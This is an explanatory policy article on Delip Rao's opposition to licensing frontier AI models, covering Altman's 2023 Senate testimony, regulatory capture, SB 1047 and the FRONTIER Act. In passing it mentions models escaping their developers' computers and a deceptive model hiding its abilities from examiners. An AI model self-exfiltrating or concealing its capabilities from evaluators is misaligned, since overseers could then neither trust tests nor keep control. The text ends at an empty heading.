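# Delip Rao on AI licensing and regulatory capture by frontier labs

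## Delip Rao and the licensing proposal of May 2023

Delip Rao, a natural language processing researcher, opposes proposals to make companies obtain a government licence before they build the most capable AI models. He thinks such a rule would protect the leading AI companies and disadvantage academics, open-source developers and startups. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, proposed such a rule to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023.

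According to his Office Hours career profile, *Delip Rao*, Rao did graduate study and research at Johns Hopkins University, then held research posts at Twitter and at Amazon, where he worked on language understanding for the Alexa assistant. In late 2014 he founded Joostware, a consultancy that did AI research for large corporations and some startups. He has also assessed AI companies' technology for venture capital investors. In 2016 he co-founded the Fake News Challenge, a non-profit that brought programmers and AI researchers together to work on fact-checking. He co-wrote a textbook on language processing with PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks.

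Since 2020 Rao has run Page Street Labs, which has a newsletter on AI research. One issue, *GPT-3 and A Typology of Hype*, offered readers a way to separate the science from the excitement around OpenAI's GPT-3 model. His recent papers come from the University of Pennsylvania. *NSF-SciFy* (Rao, You and colleagues, 2025), which lists that affiliation for all four authors, extracted 2.8 million scientific claims from about 400,000 summaries of US National Science Foundation grants. His author page in the ACL Anthology, an archive of computational linguistics papers, is titled *Delip Rao* and lists work from 2008 to 2026, including a 2025 paper with Penn colleagues on catching errors in the reasoning of language models.

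### What Altman proposed

The hearing took place two months after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most powerful model. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired it, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was the senior Republican. The witnesses were Altman; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University and a well-known critic of current AI. The mood was friendly. Dick Durbin, chair of the full Judiciary Committee, said he could not recall large companies coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them", according to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

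In his opening statement, Altman said only that the government might combine licensing with testing for developing and releasing models above some threshold of capability. He was more specific when John Kennedy of Louisiana asked each witness for two or three concrete rules. Altman first proposed "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and that could also revoke licences. The agency would enforce safety standards, and a model would have to pass tests for dangerous capabilities before anyone deployed it. One test would check whether the model can copy itself and escape from its developer's computers. Altman also wanted independent experts to audit the results, so that neither the company nor the agency would be the only judge.

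This is a licensing regime in the strict sense, a rule that forbids developing or releasing certain AI models without government permission, which the government can later withdraw. Lindsey Graham of South Carolina compared it to the system for nuclear power plants, which nobody in the United States may build without a federal licence. He asked whether the threat of being put out of business should be part of the scheme. Altman replied, "Clearly, that should be part of what an agency can do."

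Which models would need a license depends on where the threshold is set. Jon Ossoff of Georgia pointed out that any law would have to define what it regulates, and asked Altman for a definition. Altman said the easiest option would be a threshold for the computing power that goes into a model, which regulators could raise or lower over time. He said he would prefer a threshold based on capabilities, and suggested two off the cuff, the ability to persuade or manipulate people and the ability to help create new biological agents.

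The hearing did not bring out a practical difference between computing and capability thresholds. A developer knows roughly how much computing power a training run will use before it starts, so under a computing threshold it can know in advance that it needs permission. Capabilities are harder to predict. Often the developer has to train and test the model to discover them, and by then it is too late to license its development. Persuasion is also a very broad criterion, since any fluent chatbot can influence somebody's beliefs to some degree.

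Altman also put the scheme in the future. When Mazie Hirono of Hawaii doubted that anyone could license so vast a technology, he answered that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today". He had in mind systems approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and he was unsure how far off that was. On this account GPT-4 itself would have needed no licence. (Altman's own enthusiasm did not last: by May 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported, he was warning senators against ill-considered rules that would slow American AI down.)

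The proposal gave little detail beyond this. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, an essay from the week of the hearing, noted how little work anyone had done on what such a system would look like. Margot Kaminski, a legal scholar at the University of Colorado, told the newsletter she was "a little perplexed" by the proposal, which did not match existing laws. She also warned that requiring a licence to generate political speech with AI would probably violate the US Constitution, because it would restrain speech before anyone had spoken. The essay added that licensing might miss the dangers Altman feared most, since a model good enough at deception could hide its abilities from the examiners. These are reasons to doubt that licensing would work, whoever gained from it. Nobody had yet written the rule, so any prediction in May 2023 about whom it would hurt had to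 assume its terms.

### The promise to spare small developers

Altman raised the worry about small competitors himself. He told Ossoff that a new law should not stop innovation by smaller companies, open-source projects and small-scale researchers, and that less capable models should come under "a different framework". When Peter Welch of Vermont later asked what could go wrong with a new agency, Altman said it might slow American industry and let China move ahead. He said it might also impose a burden that "a company like us could handle but a smaller one couldn't", and added that this had clearly happened with regulation before. He said the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead.

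But he added that small developers would "still need" to comply with some rules, which he did not specify, because a smaller model can also do great harm.

The promise is also narrower than it sounds, because Altman's threshold depends on a model's scale or capability, not the size of the organisation behind it. A startup that fine-tunes a modest model would be exempt, but one trying to compete with OpenAI's best models would need a licence just as it became a serious rival. Altman said the computing threshold might fall as researchers find more efficient algorithms, in which case previously exempt projects would need a licence without having grown.

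Much of what people call open-source AI consists of models with open weights, meaning that the developer publishes the model's parameters (the numbers, set in training, that determine its behaviour) for anyone to download, run and modify. If the government revokes the developer's licence, the developer cannot recall those copies, whereas a company that keeps its model on its own servers can switch it off. A revocable licence therefore fits the way OpenAI distributes its leading models much better than it fits open weights, even if the rule is worded the same for both.

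Cory Booker of New Jersey pressed Altman on whether a few companies would control the technology. Altman expected many people to build models but only a small number to work at the leading edge, because of the resources required. He saw some danger in that but also a benefit, since regulators would have fewer companies to watch. Much of his answer on wider access concerned companies that pay to build products on OpenAI's models, though he also praised startups that create their own. The difference matters to a critic of licensing because a business that builds on OpenAI's model is a customer that depends on OpenAI's prices and terms.

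Investors use *moat* to mean a lasting advantage that keeps competitors from catching up. The cost of training a frontier model (a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time) was already a moat in 2023, as Altman conceded in his answer to Booker. A critic has to show that a licence would add to that advantage.

### Marcus and Montgomery on a new agency

Marcus agreed with Altman that there should be an agency, and went further by calling for a Cabinet-level organisation in the United States. He had also argued for an international one. His model was the Food and Drug Administration, which reviews medicines before they go on sale. A developer would have to make a safety case explaining why the benefits outweigh the harms, and qualified outside scientists would examine it. The agency would keep monitoring products after release and have the power to recall them.

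Marcus's emphasis differed from Altman's, though. He was most concerned about deploying AI to something like 100 million people without outside review. He repeatedly distinguished this from research, which he thought should continue. An academic group could accept his version more easily than a rule that required permission before training.

In her prepared remarks, Montgomery instead argued for what IBM called "precision regulation" (O'Brien, 2023), which meant regulating particular uses of AI, most strictly where the risk is highest, rather than the technology itself. Under this approach, a company using AI to screen job applicants might have to assess it for bias, whichever model it used. Montgomery endorsed the similar approach of the EU's AI Act, which was then still a draft.

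When Graham asked whether the country needed an agency for the technology, she said, "I don't think so." Asked whether AI tools should require a licence, she said "some of them, potentially, yes". She resisted an agency on the grounds that existing regulators could already act on present harms and Congress should not slow them down, although she accepted the reply from Chris Coons of Delaware that those regulators lacked money and powers. She was more open to the idea with Booker, telling him she could "absolutely" imagine a need for a specialised monitoring body. She stressed that government needed the skills and resources to regulate uses of AI, then said yes when he asked whether she would encourage Congress to work out the right agency. She still did not propose that the agency license models, and one of the two large companies testifying was still arguing mainly for a different kind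 of rule.

Hirono found a weak point in IBM's position. The same general-purpose system can write a joke or help with election fraud, so its maker cannot easily classify it by use. That is the best reason for regulating the model, and it holds regardless of what OpenAI stood to gain.

### What kind of licence

The word "licence" covered several different things in the debate, and the objections to one do not always apply to the others.

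A licence to *develop* a model requires permission before training begins, so it can stop an experiment whose results nobody outside the laboratory would have used. A licence to *release* a model applies only when the developer offers it to the public or publishes its weights. Altman's opening statement covered both, while Marcus mostly argued for control over release. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, which hosts open models, suggested a third possibility to The Verge that week, in which, above some threshold, the individual developer would hold a professional licence, much as a doctor does.

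Registration is a weaker requirement than licensing. A developer must tell the government what it is building, and perhaps how it has tested it, but does not have to wait for approval. The burden is paperwork. A rule called registration can still work as a licence if officials may reject a filing or delay it indefinitely.

An open-source licence is a copyright licence in which a program's author, with no government involvement, permits other people to use, change and share the program, sometimes on conditions such as keeping the author's name attached. It is separate from the government licence in Altman's scheme, under which a developer could release a model with a permissive open-source licence and still need the government's permission to publish it. This overlap makes the two easy to confuse.

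Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, objected to a licence to develop AI, writing that it "would be like requiring a license to write code". The comparison is a strong argument against a rule that covers every training run, but a much weaker one against a rule limited to a few very expensive models, which is what Altman said he wanted.

### What regulatory capture means

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation serves the regulated industry, or its leading firms, instead of the public. Hawley and Marcus warned of different forms of it at the hearing. Hawley doubted the idea of an agency because agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate"; he preferred to let people who had been harmed sue the companies. Marcus feared rules that looked impressive but changed nothing, except that they would "keep out the little players" who could not meet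 the burden of complying.

Capture can therefore make a rule too weak or too burdensome. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, told The Verge that licensing could become a box-ticking exercise, after which companies would carry on as before without real liability. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, feared the burden: "Regulation invariably favours incumbents and can stifle innovation." Both complaints can be true of the same rule if its paperwork is expensive and its safety tests are easy. But they suggest different remedies, since West wanted firmer accountability and Mostaque was worried about regulation itself.

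The charge of capture also runs together three separate claims about what companies do and what follows.

One version of the regulatory capture charge is that the leading companies ask for a rule *because* it will give them a private advantage. Evidence for this would have to show what executives wanted, for example through internal documents or a pattern of supporting only the rules that hurt rivals. The benefit to a company is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't prove motive. Marcus, who had just warned of capture, told the senators that Altman's sincerity about the dangers was plain to someone sitting beside him. That is thin evidence too, but it is consistent with Marcus's warning, because a person can honestly fear a technology and also propose the remedy that suits his company.

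Another concerns influence over the content of the rule, which one would judge by looking at who drafted the thresholds, who lobbied for exemptions and who staffed the agency. Staffing came up at the hearing, when Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the rules he was proposing. Altman said he loved his current job and offered to send recommendations of people who could do it. A regulator of frontier AI needs people who understand frontier AI, and in 2023 many of them worked for the companies it would regulate. Blumenthal, drawing on his years in law enforcement, said the companies would run "circles" around a new agency that lacked its own scientific expertise.

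The last claim is about effect. A rule protects incumbents if it keeps out competitors who would otherwise have entered, whatever the motives of those who sought it. Understanding AI warned that a licensing regime could entrench Google and OpenAI by making it harder for startups to build their own models. The usual mechanism is a fixed cost. An application that takes a team of lawyers and several months of testing is a small burden for a company with thousands of employees, but may lead a company of twenty to give up. Establishing the effect would require comparing the market under the rule with the market as it would have been without it, where the cost of computing power already kept most people out.

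## What Rao has said about licensing and the leading labs

Rao's objection to licensing dates to posts he wrote in May 2023, the month of Altman's testimony. Searches found neither the text of those posts nor any comment by him on SB 1047, California's 2024 AI safety bill. The available record consists of a newsletter essay from July 2020, the opening lines of a few later newsletters, and four posts on X from 2025 and 2026, which a news aggregator stored alongside the stories that prompted them. None of these is about licensing itself.

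Rao's surviving statements show what he thought about some of the premises, but they do not settle whether he objected to every kind of licence or whether he thought Altman meant to shut out rivals.

His view of SB 1047 is also hard to guess. The bill would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. It was not a licensing law, because developers would not have needed the state's permission to train or release a model. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, called it "centrally a transparency bill". Early versions would have set up a Frontier Model Division in the state government, but the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, dropped the division in August 2024 on industry advice, according to Maria Bustamante, who followed the bill for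 a European legal newsletter. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

The bill would also have created CalCompute, a public computing cluster offering cheap access to the researchers and startups Rao worries about. Senator Scott Wiener's office described the cluster after the veto in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. An opponent of licensing could have welcomed the cluster and still disliked the safety duties, or found the bill acceptable once the new division was removed.

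### Budget and talent as the only moats

Rao's most useful statement for the licensing argument is a short remark on moats in the 2020 essay, written when nobody in Congress was discussing licences. GPT-3 had just gone viral, and OpenAI offered it only through an API, so outside programs could send text to the company's servers and get a reply, but the model itself stayed with the company. The remark comes early in the essay, among some technical notes, and Rao does not develop it.

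Rao reasoned that because OpenAI had trained GPT-3 entirely on publicly available data, "the only moats to reproducing the work are budget and talent". He put the training budget at roughly $10 million to $15 million and expected it to fall significantly within a year, because researchers were finding ways to train the Transformer (the neural network design behind GPT-3) faster and with fewer resources. Talent was the harder problem, but he thought Baidu, Google, Facebook, Amazon and "some very select startups" could overcome it.

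If that is right, a licence would add a barrier that the technology does not create. A rival can raise money and hire engineers, and better algorithms let it do more with both, but they do not shorten the wait for official approval. A lab that had lost its technical lead could still hold a licence that its challengers were waiting for. This argument against licensing is an inference from the essay, and Rao did not make it in 2020.

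The passage is less helpful to academics than one might expect, because Rao's list includes no university. He was describing a contest among very large companies and a handful of well-funded startups that already excluded everybody else. He also predicted a falling cost only for reproducing GPT-3, a fixed target. The leading companies move on to larger models, so the current frontier model gets more expensive to build even as last year's gets cheaper to copy. A licence that applied only at the current frontier would mostly affect firms that already had the money to build there.

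Rao's forecast that open-source developers might replicate models like GPT-3 held up fairly well. Two models of similar size appeared in 2022, about two years after GPT-3. Meta made the larger version of its OPT model available to researchers on request, and BigScience, an international research collaboration, published the weights of BLOOM. Both projects needed substantial resources, and BigScience trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer.

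The better-known test came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that rivalled OpenAI's o1 at step-by-step reasoning. William Falcon, chief executive of Lightning AI, told Fortune (*DeepSeek just flipped the AI script in favor of open source*, 2025) that open-source developers do not have to work out a closed company's whole recipe, and that a few improved techniques had been enough. If so, talent protects the leading labs less than Rao supposed, because other teams can use a published technique without having to discover it themselves. Falcon had an interest in saying this, since his company sells a platform for training and running open models. He also expected R1 to hurt smaller model companies such as Cohere and Mistral most, since OpenAI and Anthropic at least had billions in revenue. Cheap open models can therefore hurt some of the startups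 that critics of licensing want to protect.

The word "only" is the weakest part of Rao's sentence. OpenAI described where GPT-3's training data came from but never released the full collection, so a rival had to rebuild part of it. Public data is also not necessarily free to use. The newsletter directory Reletter lists a series of technical posts that Rao later wrote about the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI. If courts make developers pay for the text they train on, data becomes another moat that favours rich companies, even if no AI regulator is involved.

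### How much danger there is to prevent

The case for a licence depends on both how much harm it would prevent and whom it would burden. Rao has said little about this, but what he has said is suggestive.

Rao took the models' abilities seriously. In 2020 he wrote that dismissing GPT-3 as hype was "throwing the champagne with the cork". He admitted that he had made this kind of mistake himself when a neural network won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin and he failed to see its importance for a year or more. But he also thought that people who credited GPT-3 with sentience or general intelligence were clueless or irresponsible. He expected bias, fairness, explainability, transparency and hostile uses to become urgent problems as such models spread.

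In 2023, Altman had different worries from Rao's, such as a model escaping from its developer's computers. Most of the problems on Rao's list depend on where people use a model. A small model can be unfair, and a licence for the largest models would not cover it. Hostile uses are the exception, since a more capable model may well be more dangerous in those cases.

A later newsletter hints at how Rao saw the danger from frontier models. After US authorities arrested a Google engineer for allegedly stealing AI secrets, Rao recalled first guessing that somebody had leaked the weights of Gemini, Google's leading model. His reaction to that possibility was "Not great, but not terrible either". The charges turned out to concern Google's chips and data centres.

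A leak of that kind is close to the worst case for supporters of licensing, because no regulator could recall the copies. Rao made light of it in a joke at the top of a post. It would be wrong to infer a general view of risk from that joke, and he was talking about the models of that time. But someone who is unworried by such leaks will see little benefit in licensing, and could reject it even if it placed almost no burden on small developers.

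### Closed models and the DeepSeek dispute

Rao's complaint about secrecy is much better documented. In the 2020 essay he wrote that the opaqueness of OpenAI's API hindered outside researchers, who could send GPT-3 questions and study its answers but could not examine the model itself. He thought most of the demonstration videos circulating at the time showed hand-picked results, and he advised readers to take claims from a company's publicity department "with a fist of salt". He also said he had not applied for access to the API, partly to avoid being bound by its terms of use. Researchers who rely on a closed model need the company's permission to study it, and may have to accept conditions on how they use the results.

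Rao returned to the subject in January 2025, when OpenAI was making claims about how DeepSeek had built its models. He posted that nobody could trust those claims because OpenAI's own work was closed.

The main dispute that month was over distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model to imitate a stronger model's answers to many questions. OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. Nolan (2025) explained in Fortune why this was plausible but hard to prove. OpenAI hid o1's full chain of thought, the working it produces before an answer, but the step-by-step responses that users did see might have been enough to help train a rival. To show exactly what DeepSeek had done, OpenAI would probably have needed DeepSeek's internal data.

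Rao was right that outsiders had no good way to check, but OpenAI's secrecy was only part of the reason. DeepSeek had been open about its weights and methods but had not published its training data. The question might therefore have remained unsettled even if OpenAI had published all its evidence, such as records of suspicious accounts.

Rao had once recommended a mild version of the practice himself. In 2020 he suggested a business that would use GPT-3 to label data for training more conventional models, with people checking its work. He called this "human-in-the-loop model distillation". He was not proposing to clone GPT-3, but a model's owner partly decides, through the terms of use, where using the model's output becomes copying the model.

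The January post relates to licensing only indirectly, and it could be used to argue for or against it. A licence might entrench companies whose claims nobody can check. But Altman's proposal included audits by independent experts, and a regulator with the power to demand them could make OpenAI disclose information it now keeps private. Whether that would satisfy someone like Rao depends on who sees the results, since university researchers would learn nothing from an audit that the agency kept confidential.

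### The proposed ban on Chinese models

In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House its suggestions for a national AI plan. It described DeepSeek as "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled" and proposed restrictions on Chinese AI. TechRadar's *OpenAI calls on US government to ban DeepSeek* quotes the proposal as covering Chinese equipment "and models that violate user privacy and create security risks". This wording does not make clear whether OpenAI meant all Chinese models or only those with these problems. The ban would apply in "Tier 1" countries, the close allies that the Biden administration's chip export rules treated most favourably.

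Around then, Rao mocked a company and its chief executive in a post. The aggregator links the post to two stories, one of them about OpenAI's proposal, so he may have meant OpenAI and Altman or someone else. The post is poor evidence of what he thought about the ban.

The Internet Governance Project's *OpenAI's Manifesto* (2025) was clearer than Rao's jibe. It accused OpenAI of trying to "cloak its protectionist policies in democratic garb" and placed the proposal in a line with earlier American campaigns against Huawei and TikTok. This argument is close to the regulatory capture charge that people make against licensing, but Rao's jibe does not show that he shares the Project's view.

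Not all of OpenAI's reasons apply to open weights. One was that Chinese law obliges DeepSeek to hand over user data on demand. That is a real concern for anyone who uses DeepSeek's own app, but not for a university that runs the downloaded weights on its own machines, since nothing goes back to China. OpenAI also worried that the Chinese Communist Party could make DeepSeek manipulate its models to cause harm. That concern does apply to downloaded copies, because a developer could train the manipulation into the weights. Banning only the app would deal with the data problem and have little effect on researchers, while banning the models would deal with both problems but take some of the strongest open-weight models away from academics and startups.

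Such a ban differs from a licensing regime because it depends on a model's country of origin, which DeepSeek could not change. Under Altman's 2023 plan, a Chinese or American developer could in principle have applied for a license and passed the tests.

### Universities and the Pentagon

The last two posts have even less to do with licensing. In December 2025 Rao was dismayed that a federal science programme had listed only companies as participants. He publishes from a university, so he had his own reasons to notice. He was complaining about who gets a place in public science, and no rule had barred universities from building anything.

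If universities lack computing power and a say in policy, defeating a licensing bill won't give them either. A programme like CalCompute would help academics more, and a government could set one up whether or not it licenses frontier models.

In February 2026 the Pentagon was pressuring Anthropic over the company's limits on military use of its Claude models. Rao criticised the Pentagon, although he openly disliked Anthropic's policies. His willingness to side with one of the leading labs against the state makes it harder to read him as simply hostile to them.

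The episode also suggests an objection to licensing that is separate from the concern about protecting incumbents. A government that can revoke a company's licence can threaten to do so for reasons unrelated to safety, and the company may give in without challenging the threat. On that view, licensing would harm the labs. Rao is not on record as drawing this connection, and his criticism of the Pentagon does not commit him to it. Congress could reduce the scope for such pressure by writing a licensing law with fixed grounds for revocation and a right of appeal to the courts.

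## Would a licence shut out academics, open-source developers and startups?

The argument that a licence would exclude smaller developers has four premises. First, complying with a licence costs about the same for small and large applicants. Second, a small developer cannot bear that cost or spread it over a large business. Third, any threshold meant to exempt small developers will eventually stop exempting them. Fourth, a developer who has published a model's weights cannot monitor how people use the copies or recall them.

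Altman conceded much of the first two premises at the Senate hearing. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan support the third in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They argue that training costs fall so fast that any given level of capability will soon be within reach of too many developers to police. Jeremy Howard (2023) supports the fourth in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, and adds that having to ask for permission helps established companies. The argument here is theirs, not Rao's.

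### What a licence adds to the cost of a model

Kapoor and Narayanan used the example of Falcon, then one of the most capable open language models. Its developer trained it on 384 Nvidia A100 chips for 60 days, or about 553,000 chip-hours. Amazon rented out such chips for $1.44 to $4.10 an hour, so the run would have cost $0.8 million to $2.3 million at those rates. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that it cost under $1 million, since bulk buyers usually pay less.

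If a licence cost $1 million in lawyers, testing and staff time (an assumption, since Altman gave no estimate), it would raise the cost of the Falcon run by 126% at the lowest rate and 44% at the highest. A company spending $100 million on a run would pay 1% more.

Chip rental is only part of the cost of a model, so these percentages overstate the burden on small developers. They also depend heavily on the assumed licence price. At $50,000, a licence would add 2% to 6% to the cost of the Falcon run, which would be unlikely to affect the decision to build the model.

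A threshold would change the result. If the rule applied only to runs costing more than $10 million, Falcon's developer would need no licence and pay nothing extra, while the $100 million run would still cost 1% more. The cost argument therefore applies to the kind of licence Altman described only if the threshold is lowered or covers people it was meant to exempt.

A licence would also delay startups. Howard pointed out that a newcomer would have to apply before building anything as good as the best existing model. While it waits, a startup has to pay its staff out of investors' money, whereas an established lab can use revenue from its existing models. Even if the threshold were set near the frontier, a startup trying to match the best models would still have to wait.

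### Whether the threshold would stay out of reach

Kapoor and Narayanan used image recognition to show how fast costs can fall. Training a system to the same level of performance became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. If the cost of language models fell at the same rate, a model that cost $100 million would cost about $2.3 million seven years later. The same $1 million licence would then add 44% to its cost.

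That holds for a threshold fixed at a level of capability. With a computing threshold, however, cheaper chips mean more developers can afford to cross it, while better algorithms let some drop below it because they need fewer operations to reach the same capability.

A regulator worried about safety will dislike that second effect. A model that can help somebody make a pathogen is just as dangerous when it costs $2 million as when it cost $100 million. This gives the regulator a good reason to lower the computing threshold over time, as Altman had said it might. Lowering it need not be a sign of capture, since a regulator could do so without being lobbied.

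One way around this is to define the frontier in relative terms. The Center for Data Innovation notes that the EU's AI Act does this in part by tying "high-impact capabilities" to those of the most advanced models. This kind of threshold rises as the leading models improve, so it exempts developers who are behind, but it also lets dangerous models from last year escape scrutiny.

The Institute for Law & AI warned in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on California's plans, that numerical thresholds are especially likely to become obsolete. The EU's computing threshold is 10^25 operations, according to Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*. The European Commission can amend it without passing a new law, so a European startup below the threshold today cannot be sure of staying there.

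Developers can cross a threshold more quickly by fine-tuning. Someone who adapts a large open-weight model may do very little training, yet end up with a model that meets the legal definition of a frontier model. This problem came up when the Center for AI Policy (2023), a new advocacy group in Washington, proposed a federal authority to license frontier AI development. Readers objected that one of its draft criteria, training on more than a trillion tokens (the fragments of text a model learns from), would cover nearly all of Meta's Llama models, which thousands of outsiders were already working with. The group then added people working with the big labs' models to its description of who would need to comply. It had apparently not meant to regulate hobbyists, which suggests that a threshold can easily do so by accident.

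### A bill with three tiers

The most detailed recent attempt to draw these lines in the United States is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill licenses the outside organisations that inspect developers, not the developers themselves. Zvi Mowshowitz, who had not yet read the bill in full, described it loosely in *AI #179 Part 2* when he said that its "full licensing scheme" applied only to developers with very large revenue and AI spending.

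| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new frontier model; report serious safety incidents, normally within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | As above, with revenue over $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending in the past 36 months | Also publish and follow a safety framework, pay for a yearly independent audit, and register |
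| Very large frontier developer | As above, with revenue over $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending in the past 36 months | Also hire a government-licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months on whether the safety measures are adequate |

The top tier contains roughly five companies, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post from the Canary Institute. The bill places no obligations on developers below its computing threshold, and Falcon's developer is far below it. Even if all 384 chips had run at their peak speed of about 312 trillion operations a second for the whole 60 days, they would have performed about 6 × 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of the threshold.

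Registration resembles a licence in that a large developer may not build or run a frontier model without a current filing. But the filing contains only the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts, and the bill gives officials no power to reject it on safety grounds. The fee has to cover the cost of running the register.

The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security may only raise the bill's thresholds. Lowering them to cover smaller developers would take another Act of Congress. Mowshowitz reported that the first analysis he saw condemned the bill because the regulator could change the thresholds.

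Some of the bill's supporters criticise that protection. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, wants the Under Secretary to be able to lower the computing threshold if better algorithms make smaller training runs dangerous, and the Canary Institute asks for the same change in its post. Their reasoning is sound on safety, but the change would remove the bill's best guarantee to small developers.

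The bill's treatment of fine-tuning is still a weakness. The bill counts the operations used in both the original training run and any later fine-tuning, so a light adaptation of a model already over the threshold is also over it. It is less clear whether the person who adapted it becomes a frontier developer, which the bill defines as an entity that "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". Congress could settle this by adding one sentence. If fine-tuning counts as training, a two-person startup could have to file a report before releasing its version. The report would be fairly short, covering such things as intended uses, restrictions and any risk assessments, but the maximum penalty for breaking the reporting rules is $1 million per violation per day.

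LegiScan lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and its prospects are uncertain. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills that month. The Trump administration has a "voluntary framework" for frontier models, which it reportedly finalised in early August without publishing. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. An unpublished rule is worse for a small developer than a badly drafted one, because outsiders can't check whom it covers.

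### Academics

Few academics train frontier models, because they cannot afford the chips. A licence for frontier training would therefore seldom stop a university project. It would affect academics mainly by changing the supply of open models.

Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, lists what researchers gain from models with published weights, although he is otherwise critical of open-source AI. Researchers can keep the same version throughout an experiment, let other people reproduce the work, and study the model's internal mechanisms. If licensing led companies to stop publishing weights, academics would lose these benefits even if they were exempt themselves.

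Kapoor and Narayanan go further and think a diverse group of academics, companies and non-profits should develop and evaluate state-of-the-art models, because this would be a better way to find the risks. Their case is stronger for evaluation than for development, which requires expensive chips.

A research exemption is the obvious remedy. Atkinson, a former lawyer at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes open models, proposes a narrow safe harbour for genuine non-commercial research that meets strict conditions. That would suit a university laboratory, though perhaps not one that works with a company or hopes to sell its results.

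The FRONTIER Act has no such exemption, but its spending test has a similar effect. Although many universities take in more than $50 million over three years, and so would not be protected by the revenue test alone, none is likely to spend $1 billion on developing AI in that time. King would weaken this protection at the top tier by making a frontier developer "very large" if it met *either* the revenue test or the spending test. He has in mind AI companies that spend heavily before they earn anything. But a university with large hospitals can have revenue above $5 billion, and under his version it would need a licensed verifier as soon as it counted as a frontier developer. If fine-tuning a model were enough to count, one modest research project could trigger that requirement.

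### Open-source developers

Howard argues that open models are general-purpose tools, and that nobody can guarantee a language model will never help someone do harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. A developer who must guarantee safety can therefore only keep the model on its own servers and let the public use it through a restricted service such as ChatGPT. People inside the company still have the full model, and Howard feared that this difference in access would give a few companies enormous power.

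This argument is convincing for a duty to prevent misuse or to monitor how people use a model after release, but much less so for a duty to test a model before release and publish the results, which an open developer can do as well as a closed one. Most of the duties in the FRONTIER Act's lowest tier are of the second kind.

The bill's emergency powers are harder to reconcile with open weights. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk for up to 45 days, and then for renewable periods of 90 days. By default, the suspension order would also cover fine-tuned versions and later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted together with them. A university that had already downloaded the weights and was working alone might not have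 to stop using them.

Congress can also leave open models out of a law. The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate bill from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require certain companies to be able to shut down their models. According to Mowshowitz, it applies only to models that a company hosts, so it does not cover open weights. He regards this as special treatment for models that are unsafe because nobody can switch them off. He also argues that no law can let everyone publish any model they like and still deal with catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks. Defenders of open models have to either accept some limit in the worst cases or argue that the danger is small.

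Atkinson objects to exemptions for a different reason. He thinks open models should meet the same legal and ethical standards as closed ones, since publishing a model does not excuse copyright infringement or privacy breaches committed in making it. He also finds little evidence that open models have broken up the AI oligopoly or benefited society more than closed ones. DeepSeek's R1 is some evidence against him on competition, though it does not affect his point about copyright. Holding open and closed models to the same standards also need not involve a licence, because a court can apply copyright law to an open developer without an agency approving the model first.

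### Startups

Startups that merely build on OpenAI's models would not need a licence. Whether those that adapt open weights would need one depends on how the law treats fine-tuning. Only a startup that trains its own frontier model would have to apply in every case.

That last kind of startup is seldom small. In 2023 Howard estimated that training a leading model cost about $100 million. Anyone who can raise that much can pay $1 million for a licence, and a long wait or a refusal is a greater risk than the fee. The argument that a licence would cost too much is therefore weakest for the startups most likely to threaten the leading labs.

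Some of these companies also have more money than their sales suggest. In a post, the Canary Institute welcomed the lack of a revenue minimum in the FRONTIER Act's lowest tier, because an earlier draft would have exempted rich laboratories that trained frontier models but had no revenue. The institute's example was Safe Superintelligence, which investors had valued at $32 billion.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue more broadly, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, that frontier AI laws should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. This would spare a small firm that fine-tuned a very large model, whereas a computing threshold alone might cover it. In a press release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, a supporter similarly says the FRONTIER Act's spending test lets smaller innovators avoid unnecessary red tape. That is right for the two upper tiers,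 but the lowest tier still depends on computing power alone.

### What a licence could prevent

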